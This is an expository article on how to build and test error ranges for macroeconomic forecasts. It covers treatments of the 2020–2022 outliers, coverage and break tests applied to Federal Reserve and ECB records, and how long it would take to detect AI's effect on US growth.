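Many forecasting models use stochastic volatility, in which the size of shocks drifts gradually and this month's size is the best guess for next month's. Such a model treats the jump in volatility in April 2020 as lasting, so its forecast ranges stay very wide for a long time afterwards. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and Mertens, 2024) adds a multiplier for the size of each series' shocks, equal to 1 in most months and between 2 and 20 in rare ones. The model can then treat an extreme month as a one-off without raising its estimate of lasting volatility.

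In tests on sixteen monthly US series, this approach gave forecast ranges that were much less sensitive to the extreme data than those of a standard model. The version with outliers fitted both the pandemic and earlier volatile periods best, and in forecasts of the decades before 2020 it did at least as well as ordinary stochastic volatility. These results from before 2020 are stronger evidence than a good fit to 2020 alone, which any model designed for that year ought to achieve. The model also estimates how often outliers occur, so its ranges for future months allow for new ones.

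All three treatments deal with brief, large shocks that mostly reverse, but the inflation errors of 2021 and 2022 came one after another, with inflation above the forecast each time. A wider distribution makes such a run less surprising but leaves the center of the forecast too low throughout. A separate test is needed to tell whether a run of errors is an outlier or a structural break.

### Mixing calm and crisis years

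The most explicit treatment is to describe calm and crisis years separately and then combine them. Suppose growth errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1.2 points in 95 percent of years, and normal with a standard deviation of 5 points in the other 5 percent. Then

RMSE = √(0.95 × 1.2² + 0.05 × 5²) = √2.618 = 1.62

A range of plus or minus 1.62 extends 1.35 standard deviations on each side in a calm year and contains 82 percent of calm-year outcomes. In a crisis year, it extends only 0.32 standard deviations on each side and contains 25 percent of outcomes. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 82 + 0.05 × 25, or about 79 percent, well above the 68 percent a reader would expect from a normal distribution.

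Far from the center, bands based on a normal distribution are instead too narrow. Under a normal distribution, 99 percent of outcomes fall within 2.58 times the RMSE, here 4.17 points. In the mixture, 2.1 percent of outcomes fall outside that band, about twice the 1 percent implied by the normal distribution, and almost all of them come from crisis years.

The results depend on the assumed frequency of crises, though some depend on it far more than others.

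| Chance of a crisis year | RMSE | Share within ± one RMSE | Share within the "99 percent" band | Band that really holds 68 percent | Band that really holds 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1.38 | 74% | 98.8% | ±1.2 | ±3.9 |
| 1 in 20 | 1.62 | 79% | 97.9% | ±1.3 | ±6.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.95 | 84% | 96.8% | ±1.3 | ±8.2 |

As the assumed frequency of crises rises, the band that holds 68 percent of outcomes hardly changes, but the band that holds 99 percent more than doubles. A forecaster can therefore describe ordinary uncertainty well without knowing how often crises come. A twenty-year record is almost useless for choosing between the assumed frequencies, because the chance that it contains exactly one crisis is 27 percent whether the true rate is one year in fifty or one in ten.

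The same mixture can be used to estimate how much coverage is lost by dropping the crisis years. If one year in twenty is a crisis, a range of plus or minus 1.2, estimated from calm years alone, contains 66 percent of all outcomes, so the loss is very small. A "90 percent" band from calm years contains 87 percent of outcomes, and a "99 percent" band contains 96 percent, so outcomes fall outside the wider band almost four times as often as its label implies.

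The size of crisis errors is as hard to estimate as their frequency. The formula for the precision of an RMSE gives an estimate from two crisis errors a standard error of about 50 percent, so the 5 in the example could easily be 3 or 8. A longer history or the records of other countries would supply more crises, but using them means assuming that those crises resemble the next one in the country being forecast.

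Crisis errors also tend to lean one way. Forecasts of next-year growth were too high before both the financial crisis and the pandemic. Suppose crisis errors average −3 with a standard deviation of 4, which leaves the overall RMSE at 1.62. The chance of an outcome more than 4.17 points below the forecast is then about 2 percent, and the chance of one equally far above it is about 0.2 percent. A symmetric range hides this completely. (The lean depends on timing, since the June 2020 forecasts were far too low.)

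### Adding judgement and scenarios

The remaining treatment leaves the historical number alone and puts other information beside it. The ratings that FOMC participants give in each round are one example: each participant calls current uncertainty "higher" than over the past 20 years, "broadly similar" or "lower". The Federal Reserve condenses the answers, going back to October 2007, into an index:

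index = (number answering "higher" − number answering "lower") / number of participants

The index runs from −1 to +1. It reached +1 in June 2020, when every participant answered "higher". For growth in June 2023 it was between 0.56 and 0.78, depending on how many of the four participants who did not answer "higher" answered "lower". A similar index for the direction of risk was −0.5 for growth that month.

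In both rounds, participants correctly expected larger errors than usual but were wrong about the direction, because growth exceeded the median projection for the current year. Two rounds are limited evidence, but they give some reason to trust participants' answers about the size of errors more than their answers about the direction.

A rating of "higher" does not show how much higher uncertainty is, so most participants gave the same answer in June 2020 and June 2023, although the first date called for a range several times as wide. The standard of comparison also changes as the window moves, so a participant who expects an ordinary year in 2026 should rate uncertainty about current-year growth as "lower". The Federal Reserve does not adjust its charts to match the ratings, and the ranges stay symmetric around the median whatever participants answer.

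The Bank of England took the opposite approach when it began publishing fan charts in 1996. These charts show a forecast as bands that widen with the horizon. Britton, Fisher and Whitley (1998) explain in *The Inflation Report Projections* that staff started from the forecast errors of the previous ten years, and policymakers then adjusted the width of the fan and tilted it toward the side where they saw more risk. This produced a single distribution that reflected current judgement, but outsiders could not easily tell how much of it came from past errors and how much from the policymakers' views.

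Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting after the inflation surge. In *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he recommended that the Bank drop its fan charts and publish alternative scenarios beside its central forecast. In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation.

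A scenario is a forecast under a stated assumption, such as a higher oil price. The ECB uses scenarios together with its ranges. Its *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) includes a milder scenario, in which oil prices return to normal sooner and inflation falls below the 2 percent target in 2027 and 2028. It also includes a scenario harsher than the one staff call adverse, in which inflation stays above the baseline and growth slows considerably in 2026 and 2027. In the harsher scenario, staff assume that a large energy shock raises inflation more than proportionally, as past ones have done, which a range built from average errors cannot show.

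Scenarios are hard to check because they usually come without probabilities. If euro area inflation ends up between the baseline and the adverse scenario, nobody can say whether the scenarios were good or bad. Scenarios also cover only risks that somebody has already thought of. The ECB's scenarios for 2026, for example, deal with oil because oil prices had already jumped. Scenarios are most useful when a known shock is under way and its course is uncertain, as in mid-2026. Attaching a probability to each one would turn the set into a mixture distribution, and the weights would be hard to choose.

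### The Federal Reserve's communications review

The Fed's practice is under review. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, submitted no projections in June, so the ranges and ratings published that month reflect 18 participants instead of 19. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, reports that Warsh cited long-held views on the SEP "at least as it is currently structured". He encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting projections. His main complaint is that the interest-rate projections tie policymakers to a path, and he has not singled out the error ranges.

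Warsh set up a task force on communications, one of five. Its leaders, according to the Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026), are Peter Fisher of the University of Washington, Arminio Fraga, a former president of Brazil's central bank, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. King was the Bank's chief economist when it introduced the fan charts. He has since argued, with John Kay in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), that many economic risks cannot be given numerical probabilities.

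The SEP is under review, along with the minutes, the transcripts and the press conference, according to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*. Warsh expected recommendations by the end of 2026. These will be proposals for the Fed to consider, so the projections continue in the meantime. Outside economists have also submitted ideas. Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces* proposes that the Fed publish each participant's rate path beside the same person's forecasts for growth, unemployment and inflation, and identify the participants by name.

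If policymakers' forecasts were published with names attached, anyone could compute each policymaker's error record, but it would build up slowly. Someone who serves ten years produces only ten errors for a given horizon and time of year, too few to estimate an RMSE precisely.

The task force had not issued its recommendations by mid-November. On 12 November, Kotok (2026), in *The Fed*, introduced a commentary that weighs the potential value of the five task forces. Meanwhile, the Fed had reduced the number of meetings that include a vote on interest rates from eight a year to six, starting in 2028, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), which cites the New York Times. In that article, William English, a former head of the Fed's monetary affairs division, argued that longer gaps between votes make communication matter more.

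The method behind the error ranges could still work if the SEP ended, because the estimates rest mostly on other forecasters' records. But the record of FOMC projections and participants' ratings would end. If the Fed kept the projections but moved them to other months, it would have to match its historical errors to the new dates.

### Matching the treatment to the question

For a typical year, the right measure is a quantile or a scaled median absolute error, calculated without excluding any years. In the mixture, either measure gives a range of about plus or minus 1.3 for 68 percent coverage, whatever the true frequency of crises. An RMSE that excludes crisis years gives nearly the same range, and is acceptable if its publisher names the excluded years and states that the range is for years without a crisis. The RMSE of 1.62, which gives every year full weight, is too large for this purpose.

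For tail risk, meaning the chance of a very large miss, the crisis years are the most valuable part of the record and should be kept. Multiplying a twenty-year RMSE by 2.58 understates the risk, giving 4.2 points against 6.4 from the mixture. A mixture or a model that allows for outliers is better. The frequency and size of crises should come from a longer history or from several countries, and results should be shown for more than one crisis frequency. When a particular shock is already visible, scenarios add detail about that shock but no information about others.

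A fair comparison of forecasters uses the same years, release dates and data vintage for all of them, and reports results with and without the extreme years. For example, suppose forecaster A has an RMSE of 1.0 in nineteen ordinary years and misses 2020 by 5.5 points, while forecaster B has an RMSE of 1.2 in the ordinary years and misses 2020 by 4.5. Over all twenty years, A's RMSE is 1.57 and B's is 1.54, so B ranks first only because of 2020. If B finished the 2020 forecast three weeks later than A, its smaller miss may simply reflect the extra three weeks of information.

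## Checking coverage and stability

An institution that publishes an error range is claiming that about 70 percent of outcomes will fall inside it and that the rest will split evenly above and below. Anyone with the record of forecasts and outcomes can check this, however the institution treated unusual years. It makes sense to look at the errors first, then test their average, spread and shape, and finally check whether any of these has changed. Each check covers one horizon at a time, because forecasts can be unbiased at two quarters ahead and badly biased at eight.

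### Plotting the errors

The first step is to plot the errors at one horizon by outcome year. A lone spike points to an outlier. A long run of errors on one side of zero points to bias over that period, and errors that grow and stay large point to a break. Reifschneider and Tulip drew such plots and saw no persistent bias in most series. The exception was short-term interest rates, which forecasters had tended to overpredict since the mid-1980s.

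Plotting forecast errors over time can reveal long runs of over- or underestimation that cancel out in the average. ECB staff consistently overestimated euro area inflation excluding energy and food from 2013 to the first half of 2021, then underestimated it in the surge that followed. These errors cancel over the full sample, and a standard test finds no bias. But Chahad and colleagues found that, in samples of 48 to 58 quarters, the error changed sign three times at the four-quarter horizon and only twice at longer ones.

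Some persistence in the errors is normal because neighboring four-quarter forecasts share three of their four quarterly surprises. If each quarter's surprise counts equally, neighboring errors have a correlation of 0.75, and two normal variables with that correlation have opposite signs arccos(0.75)/π, or 23 percent, of the time. Even 48 errors should then change sign about eleven times, so three changes are far too few for overlap alone to explain.

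### Bias, coverage and symmetry before the pandemic

For 1996 to 2015, Reifschneider and Tulip tested all three properties at every horizon from zero to thirteen quarters. Their test of bias fits one equation per forecaster:

eᵢ,ₜ = α + β₁ᵢeᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂ᵢeᵢ,ₜ₋₂ + … + uᵢ,ₜ

Here eᵢ,ₜ is forecaster i's error for year t, and u is the part that earlier errors do not predict. All forecasters share a bias α, but each has its own persistence β, and their u terms can be correlated. The null hypothesis is α = 0.

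Growth forecasts were too high on average, but the bias was significant at the 5 percent level only in the current quarter, where the average error was −0.19 points. For consumer prices, the only significant bias was −0.19 points, one quarter ahead. These are two rejections in 28 tests, and chance alone would produce one or two.

The same test did find bias in interest rate forecasts. Thirteen quarters ahead, the average error for the Treasury bill rate was −1.80 points, with a p-value of 0.02. Reifschneider and Tulip attribute part of this to a fall in the economy's long-run interest rate, perhaps by 3 points over 25 years, which forecasters could only learn about slowly. So the test can detect a bias if it is large and persistent enough. The growth bias of −0.70 at the same horizon, with a p-value of 0.37, was neither large nor persistent enough.

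To check coverage, they calculated the share of errors within one RMSE of zero and compared it with 68 percent. Overlap and shared mistakes make the usual formulas unreliable, so they used simulations to judge the difference. They set α to zero in the fitted equations, drew normal shocks with the historical variances and correlations, and simulated 100 years 10,000 times. They kept the last 20 years of each run, when the starting values no longer mattered, and recorded the share of errors inside that range. The p-value is the probability that a simulated share is at least as far from 68 percent as the actual share.

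The next table gives the results at selected horizons. "Tilt" is the percentage of errors above the range minus the percentage below it.

| Horizon (quarters) | Growth: percent inside (p-value) | Growth: tilt | Consumer prices: percent inside (p-value) | Consumer prices: tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 (0.19) | −3 | 84 (0.03) | −9 |
| 1 | 76 (0.22) | −1 | 84 (0.06) | −16 |
| 2 | 67 (0.45) | −3 | 71 (0.40) | −4 |
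| 4 | 71 (0.46) | +1 | 70 (0.42) | +15 |
| 6 | 72 (0.58) | −12 | 61 (0.40) | +9 |
| 8 | 63 (0.33) | −13 | 65 (0.70) | +15 |
| 10 | 70 (0.53) | −10 | 65 (0.46) | +5 |
| 12 | 75 (0.39) | −15 | 55 (0.18) | +5 |
| 13 | 78 (0.22) | −18 | 78 (0.14) | −13 |

Coverage for growth is between 63 and 78 percent at every horizon. For consumer prices it ranges from 55 to 84 percent, and only the current-quarter figure differs significantly from 68 percent. That figure is too high, as happens when a few large errors inflate the RMSE.

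For growth and prices, no imbalance between misses above and below the range is significant at the 5 percent level, but some are large. Thirteen quarters ahead, the growth sample has 40 errors from two sources, the Congressional Budget Office and Blue Chip. The published shares imply that 31 were inside the range, one was above it and eight were below. The p-value for this imbalance is still 0.31. The two forecasters made nearly the same errors, and the errors for neighboring years were correlated, so the eight misses below the range may come from two or three events.

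Reifschneider and Tulip's warning about low power applies to all these tests. Suppose an analyst has twenty independent outcomes and rejects the 68 percent figure if nine or fewer, or eighteen or more, fall inside the range. If the figure is right, she wrongly rejects it about 5 percent of the time. If errors are 48 percent larger than assumed, true coverage is 50 percent, and she rejects the figure 41 percent of the time. If errors are twice as large as assumed, coverage is 38 percent, and she rejects it about 80 percent of the time. Correlated errors lower her chances of detecting that the range is too narrow.

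Another weakness of these tests is that the RMSE comes from the same errors that are then counted, so a period of large errors produces a wider range. Even a very poor forecaster would get coverage near 68 percent if the errors were roughly normal. For the FOMC's own projections from late 2007 to 2015, 72 percent of growth errors and 75 percent of PCE inflation errors fell inside the range, but that range also used errors up to 2015. A fair test needs a range calculated before the outcomes are known.

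### How the last pre-pandemic ranges did

The Federal Reserve published its last ranges before the pandemic in December 2019. They covered outcomes up to 2022, and the Fed based their widths on forecast errors for 1999 to 2018. At the time, a substantial majority of participants judged uncertainty to be similar to the average of the previous 20 years.

To check whether the size of errors had changed, the table puts the old one-year-ahead width of 1.6 points around the median forecasts for 2023 to 2025, each made the previous December. The median forecast for 2025 was 2.1 percent (FRED Blog, 2025). Outcomes are Federal Reserve policymakers' estimates at the end of each year, and the figure for 2025 is in FRED's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections*.

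| Outcome year | Forecast made in | Median forecast for growth (percent) | Outcome (percent) | Error (points) | Range | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | December 2019 | 2.0 | −2.4 | −4.4 | ±1.6 | No |
| 2021 | December 2019 | 1.9 | 5.5 | +3.6 | ±2.0 | No |
| 2022 | December 2019 | 1.8 | 0.5 | −1.3 | ±2.0 | Yes |
| 2023 | December 2022 | 0.5 | 2.6 | +2.1 | ±1.6 | No |
| 2024 | December 2023 | 1.4 | 2.5 | +1.1 | ±1.6 | Yes |
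| 2025 | December 2024 | 2.1 | 1.7 | −0.4 | ±1.6 | Yes |

Three of the six outcomes fell inside their 68 percent ranges. That is fewer than expected, but if the ranges were right and the outcomes independent, three or fewer would fall inside 29 percent of the time. Using revised data changes the errors (to −3.0 for 2020 and +2.7 for 2023) but doesn't move any outcome into or out of its range. The count doesn't distinguish outcomes just outside their ranges from those far outside, so it gives little information about 2020.

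The December 2019 ranges did worse for inflation. The range for 2020 was 1.0 to 2.8 percent, and inflation was just inside it, at a little above 1 percent. The ranges for 2021 and 2022 had upper ends of 3.0 and 2.9 percent, and inflation was above 5 percent in both years. No participant had thought the risks to inflation were on the upside.

In June 2025 the ECB made a similar check on its projections for euro area inflation in 2024, which was 2.4 percent. Staff's first projection, in December 2021, was 1.8 percent. Between December 2022 and December 2023 they overestimated it, almost entirely because oil and gas futures prices implied much higher energy costs than Europe paid. Most of the errors were within the 60 percent range that staff would have drawn at the time. Because all the errors are for the same year's inflation, they are closer to one successful test of the range than to a dozen.

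### Testing the whole shape

A count of outcomes inside one range ignores everything else about the distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) uses all of it. The PIT of an outcome is the probability that the forecast distribution gave to values at or below that outcome. For a normal distribution centered on the forecast, with the RMSE as its standard deviation,

PIT = Φ(error / RMSE)

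where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An outcome equal to the forecast has a PIT of 0.50, and an outcome one RMSE above it has a PIT of 0.84.

If the distributions are right, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions. Too many values near both ends mean the distributions are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they are too wide. In the mixture of calm and crisis years described earlier, a normal distribution with the overall RMSE would put 61 percent of PIT values in the middle half instead of the expected 50 percent.

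The six growth errors above, together with those for 2018 and 2019, make a small example. Market News' *Fed Economic Projections Vs. Previous Estimates* (2017) gives a December 2017 median projection of 2.5 percent for 2018, and the outcome was also 2.5 percent, according to the Federal Reserve. The December 2018 median for 2019 was 2.3 percent (Federal Reserve minutes), and the year-end estimate was 2.2 percent. The one-year-ahead width of 1.6 applies to both years.

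| Outcome year | Error / RMSE | PIT |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2019 | −0.06 | 0.48 |
| 2020 | −2.75 | 0.003 |
| 2021 | +1.80 | 0.96 |
| 2022 | −0.65 | 0.26 |
| 2023 | +1.31 | 0.91 |
| 2024 | +0.69 | 0.75 |
| 2025 | −0.25 | 0.40 |

(The forecasts for 2021 and 2022 looked two and three years ahead. The PIT puts different horizons on the same scale, which is convenient for an illustration, but a real test should keep them apart.)

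The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the share of these PIT values below any point and the share expected there if they were evenly spread. This gap is 0.16 and occurs just below the value for 2023. With eight independent values, it would have to reach 0.45 for rejection at the 5 percent level, so the test does not reject an even spread, even though the set includes the pandemic. With twenty values, the threshold would still be 0.29.

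A larger error in 2020 would not have changed the result either. If the growth forecast had missed by 10 points instead of 4.4, its PIT would have moved from 0.003 to almost zero, and the largest gap would have stayed the same. The test is sensitive to departures in the middle of the distribution but barely detects them in the tails. A better check on the tails is to calculate how likely such a large error is. Under a normal distribution, the chance that at least one of eight errors is 2.75 RMSEs or more from zero is about 5 percent, which casts some doubt on normality but is far from conclusive.

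### Has the size of errors changed?

All the tests so far treat the years as draws from one distribution. The simplest way to check whether that distribution has changed is to compute the RMSE over a moving window. The Federal Reserve's successive error ranges are already a series of such RMSEs.

A lasting break raises a rolling RMSE gradually, while an outlier raises it in one jump. If errors permanently double in size, an RMSE with a twenty-year window rises by 7 percent after one year, 32 percent after five and 58 percent after ten, and doubles after twenty. A single error about 5.6 times the usual size also raises it by 58 percent, but all at once, and the RMSE then stays at that level until that year leaves the window. The Fed's range for next-year consumer prices rose in two jumps, as 2021 and 2022 entered the window, and then stopped rising, which is the outlier pattern.

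Between the June 2023 and June 2026 ranges, outcomes for 2023 to 2025 replaced those for 2003 to 2005. The inflation range did not rise, so the three new errors were together no larger than the three old ones, within rounding.

A formal break test can regress squared errors on a step:

eₜ² = a + b × Dₜ + uₜ

D is 0 before the suspected break and 1 after it, and b measures the change in the mean squared error. If the analyst knows the date in advance, a t-statistic of about 2 for b is significant. If she tries every possible date and keeps the one with the strongest result, she needs a t-statistic of nearly 3, because testing many dates makes a large value more likely to arise by chance.

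The clearest break in the US record came in the mid-1980s, at the start of the calmer period that economists call the Great Moderation. The Fed staff's growth errors fell by the 40 percent mentioned earlier, and Tulip (2009), the source of that figure, also found that the RMSE for the GDP deflator, a broad measure of prices, fell by between a half and two-thirds. Mean squared errors were therefore 2.8 times as large before the break for growth and 4 to 9 times as large for prices. Campbell (2007) also found significantly smaller errors after the break in the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

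Only very large changes like these can be detected in a short record. Suppose twenty independent normal errors are split into two halves of ten, and the mean squared error of the later half is divided by that of the earlier half. If nothing has changed, the ratio exceeds 2.98 in 5 percent of cases. The later RMSE must therefore be more than √2.98 = 1.73 times the earlier one to be significant in a one-sided test at that level. Tulip's growth result, with a ratio of 2.8, would narrowly miss significance in a sample this small.

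| True rise in the RMSE | Chance that the test detects it |
|---|---|
| None | 5% (false alarms) |
| 50 percent | 33% |
| 73 percent | 50% |
| 100 percent | 67% |

If the typical error grew by half, a 68 percent range would cover about 50 percent of outcomes, and the increase would go undetected two times out of three.

One bad year can easily trigger the same test. If nineteen errors have the usual size and one in the later half is k times as large, the ratio is (9 + k²)/10, which passes 2.98 when k reaches about 4.6. The FOMC's June 2020 error for growth in 2020 was 5.5 points, about 4.6 times the RMSE of 1.2 for the other years in the window. The ratio is 3.0, just above the threshold, but 1.0 with 2020 left out. Measured against the first official estimate of 2020 growth, the error was 4.0 points and the ratio about 2.1, so the result also depends on the data vintage.

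But the 2.98 threshold assumes normal errors. If each year has a one in twenty chance of being a crisis, as in the earlier mixture, there is a 24 percent chance that the later ten years contain a crisis and the earlier ten do not. Many analysts would then report a break even though the distribution is stable.

Giacomini and Rossi (2009) proposed a test designed for forecasts that stop working. Their forecast breakdown test compares a model's squared errors on new data with its average squared error in the sample used to estimate it, and calls the difference the surprise loss. If surprise losses are positive on average, by more than chance would allow, the forecast has broken down. Published forecasts that rest partly on judgement have no estimation sample, but the squared error range can take its place. For growth from 2020 to 2025, the ranges in the earlier table give these surprise losses:

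| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 | 9.0 | −2.3 | 1.9 | −1.4 | −2.4 | 3.6 |

The average surprise loss of 3.6 is large next to a typical squared range of 2.6 to 4.0, but its standard error is 3.2, so the t-statistic is only 1.1 and the result is not significant. In tests on averages, a single very large value raises both the average and its standard error, and on its own gives a t-statistic of about 1, however large it is. One bad year can therefore hide the evidence from other years in the breakdown test, though the same year can make the variance ratio indicate a break. Without 2020 and 2021, the average surprise loss is −1.1, meaning that errors in the other four years were slightly smaller than the old ranges implied.

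An analyst should at least run each test with and without the unusual years. If the two results agree, the unusual years don't affect the conclusion. If they disagree, the full-sample result mostly reflects those years, and the useful evidence is whether errors stayed large afterward.

### Bias that comes and goes

The ECB's record needs a different tool, because its staff made long runs of errors in one direction and then long runs in the other. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016) built the fluctuation rationality test for this situation. It starts from a regression of the forecast error on something the forecaster knew at the time:

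eₜ₊ₕ = θ × gₜ + ηₜ₊ₕ

When g equals 1, θ is the average error, and the test is for bias. When g is the latest revision of the forecast, the test is for sluggishness. If outcomes tend to be higher than the revised forecast after an upward revision, forecasters revised too little. A forecaster who uses information well should have θ = 0 in both cases.

The analyst runs the regression over a window of, say, 32 quarters, computes a Wald statistic (for one coefficient, the square of its t-statistic), then moves the window forward a quarter and repeats. She rejects θ = 0 if the largest statistic exceeds a critical value. That value would be 3.84 for a single regression, but it has to be higher for the largest of about 70 statistics, and it depends on the length of the window relative to the sample. When the window covers about a third of the sample, the critical value is roughly 9, so she rejects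 only if the average error in some window is more than about three standard errors from zero.

Chahad and colleagues found bias in headline inflation projections with eight-year windows but not with ten-year windows. The eight-year test statistic crossed the critical value in 2007 to 2009 and again in 2020, and each crossing reflects forecast errors over the previous eight years. The peak in early 2021 reflects errors from the second quarter of 2013 to the first quarter of 2021, when inflation was low and staff kept expecting it to return to target. The 2020 crossing came before the inflation surge, so the surge cannot have caused it.

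The finding of bias in headline inflation projections is fragile. It depends on the choice of window and, at short horizons, on the first two years of the sample. When Chahad and colleagues exclude projections made up to December 2000, they find no bias up to four quarters ahead, even with short windows. The bias for inflation excluding energy and food is more robust, appearing at all horizons, for different window lengths and for different parts of the sample, though there are few data beyond three quarters ahead. Energy projections were unbiased up to five quarters ahead and biased beyond that, probably because long-dated oil futures prices reflect storage costs as well as expectations.

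Part of the bias in headline inflation forecasts came from the assumptions. With eight-year windows, the bias is significant at the 5 percent level at every horizon from two quarters on. After removing errors in all the assumptions, it remains only in the current quarter and at seven and eight quarters. Removing only the errors in assumptions taken from markets, such as oil prices and interest rates, leaves bias at four quarters and beyond. The assumptions that contributed most to the bias before the pandemic therefore seem to have been those about foreign demand and foreign prices, which staff do not take from markets.

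The sluggishness also depends on errors in the assumptions. At horizons of two quarters or more, it disappears once all of those errors are removed. A run of shocks in the same direction could also explain it, and tests on the forecast errors alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The related Giacomini and Rossi (2010) fluctuation test uses rolling windows to check whether one forecaster is better than another for part of the time. Chahad and colleagues compared ECB staff forecasts with forecasts derived from inflation-linked financial contracts. One quarter ahead, the market-based forecasts' RMSE was 14 percent higher than the staff's up to 2019 and 12 percent lower over the whole sample, which includes the surge, but the difference was not significant in any window. The only significant gap was in the current quarter, where the market-based forecasts were worse. Overall,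 the size of the forecasters' errors changed much more than their ranking.

### Did errors stay large?

For US growth, the three errors since the unusual years are +2.1, +1.1 and −0.4, as shown in the earlier table. Their RMSE is 1.4, or 1.7 if the 2023 error is measured against revised data. The last pre-pandemic range was 1.6, so there is no sign of a lasting increase in forecast errors at the one-year horizon.

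The ECB has published more on this question than the Fed, and its evidence on inflation supports the same conclusion. The ECB's inflation forecast errors one quarter ahead were large from mid-2021 until the beginning of 2023, and the ECB (2024) judged that they had since returned broadly to their pre-pandemic size. Errors four quarters ahead also returned close to their old level. Errors for inflation excluding energy and food were smaller in 2023 than before, but still somewhat larger than normal.

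One-year-ahead forecast errors for GDP growth took longer to fall, staying above their pre-pandemic average until the fourth quarter of 2023, according to the ECB. Its staff continued to overestimate growth slightly for some time afterwards. From late 2023 they also began to overestimate inflation one year ahead, mostly because gas became cheaper than futures prices had implied.

Later updates mostly confirm that errors have returned to their pre-pandemic size. Bobasu and Pierluigi (2026), in *Learning from misses*, report that errors for growth and inflation had narrowed noticeably by 2025. The ECB reported in June 2026 that one-year-ahead growth errors had fallen well below their pre-pandemic average and that inflation projections for 2025 had been very accurate. One-quarter-ahead inflation errors were in line with their pre-pandemic average of about 0.3 points. One-quarter-ahead growth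 errors were more erratic. Growth exceeded the projections for the first and third quarters of 2025 by more than usual, because firms hurried to ship goods before US tariffs rose and the effect then faded more slowly than expected.

The benchmark for growth leaves out the financial crisis, so a return to that benchmark would not show how often very large errors will occur. Even for ordinary errors, the evidence is more limited than the number of quarters suggests. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 there are twelve errors one quarter ahead. If they are independent, a 95 percent interval for the true typical error runs from 0.7 to 1.7 times the observed one. The twelve errors one year ahead overlap and provide about as much information as perhaps four independent ones, which widens the interval to between 0.6 and 2.9 times. That interval easily includes a lasting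 50 percent increase in the typical error.

The chance of detecting a change in the size of forecast errors rises slowly with more years of data. Suppose the typical error doubled permanently after the pandemic, and an analyst compares the annual errors since then with twenty from calm years before it. With three later errors, the number available at the end of 2025, she has about an even chance of detecting the change at the 5 percent level. With five, the chance is about two-thirds, and with ten, about 80 percent.

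There is also evidence that the errors changed in ways other than size. Between late 2001 and 2019, wrong assumptions about oil prices typically explained about 90 percent of the ECB's one-quarter-ahead errors for energy inflation. From 2020 to 2023 they explained about 40 percent, as gas prices moved separately from oil and governments capped or subsidized household bills. Bobasu and Pierluigi found that the relationship between growth and inflation errors also changed. Before the pandemic, growth tended to be higher than projected without any matching surprise in inflation. Since 2023, both have tended to be lower than projected. Testing growth and inflation errors separately would miss this change, which matters for estimating the probability of weak growth and low inflation in the same year.

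The return to normal error sizes may not have lasted. After war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, ECB staff expected in June 2026 that their one-year-ahead inflation error for the second quarter would be 1.5 percentage points, well above the usual size. Energy has a weight of less than 10 percent in the euro area price index, but unexpected changes in its price accounted for about 60 percent of short-term inflation errors in 2025 and 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

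## Judging AI growth effects and AI forecasters against past errors

If artificial intelligence (AI) raises US growth by more than forecasters expect, their errors will be positive on average while the surprise lasts. But ordinary errors are large, so telling such a shift from chance could take many years.

### How long a shift takes to show

Suppose growth errors are independent, with a standard deviation of σ, and that their average moves from zero to δ points and stays there. After n years, the average error has a standard error of σ/√n. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level requires an average more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold 80 percent of the time, the true shift must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, so δ must equal 2.80 × σ/√n. Solving for n gives

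n = 7.85 × (σ/δ)²

With the Federal Reserve's published RMSE of 1.7 for current-year growth, an analyst needs about 23 years to detect a lasting 1-point shift. Removing 2020 lowers the RMSE to 1.2 and the time needed to about 11 years. A 3-point shift would show in about three years even with the larger RMSE.

The RMSE for forecasts of the following year is 1.8 with 2020 and 1.7 without it, so detecting a one-point AI effect on annual growth would take 25 and 23 years, respectively. These forecasts suit the question better than June forecasts of the current year, because a forecaster in June already has first-quarter data. If AI had added a point to growth all year, the error in the June forecast would shift by only about 0.75 points. Detecting that shift would take 20 years with an RMSE of 1.2 and 40 years with an RMSE of 1.7.

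Actual waits would probably be longer. An analyst who estimates σ from only the new errors needs about two more years. Another error of 5.5 points, like the one for 2020, would alone move an eleven-year average by half a point. If she repeats the test every year at the 5 percent level, she has about a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years.

The errors since the pandemic show how easily chance can look like an AI effect. The FOMC's one-year-ahead growth errors for 2023 to 2025 averaged +0.9 points, just as businesses were adopting generative AI. With the pre-pandemic RMSE of 1.6, the standard error of that average is also 0.9, so chance alone would produce an average at least that far from zero about 31 percent of the time.

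### What forecasters expect from AI

In the most detailed survey, AI's expected effect on growth is less than one percentage point a year, even if the technology advances quickly. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, members of the public and forecasters with strong track records, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists' median forecast for average growth in 2025 to 2029 was 2.5 percent a year, higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts in the comparison, most of which were close to 2 percent.

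Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts under three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14 percent. Their median growth forecast under it was 3.3 percent for 2025 to 2029 and 3.5 percent for 2045 to 2049. They expected slow adoption, an aging population and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back.

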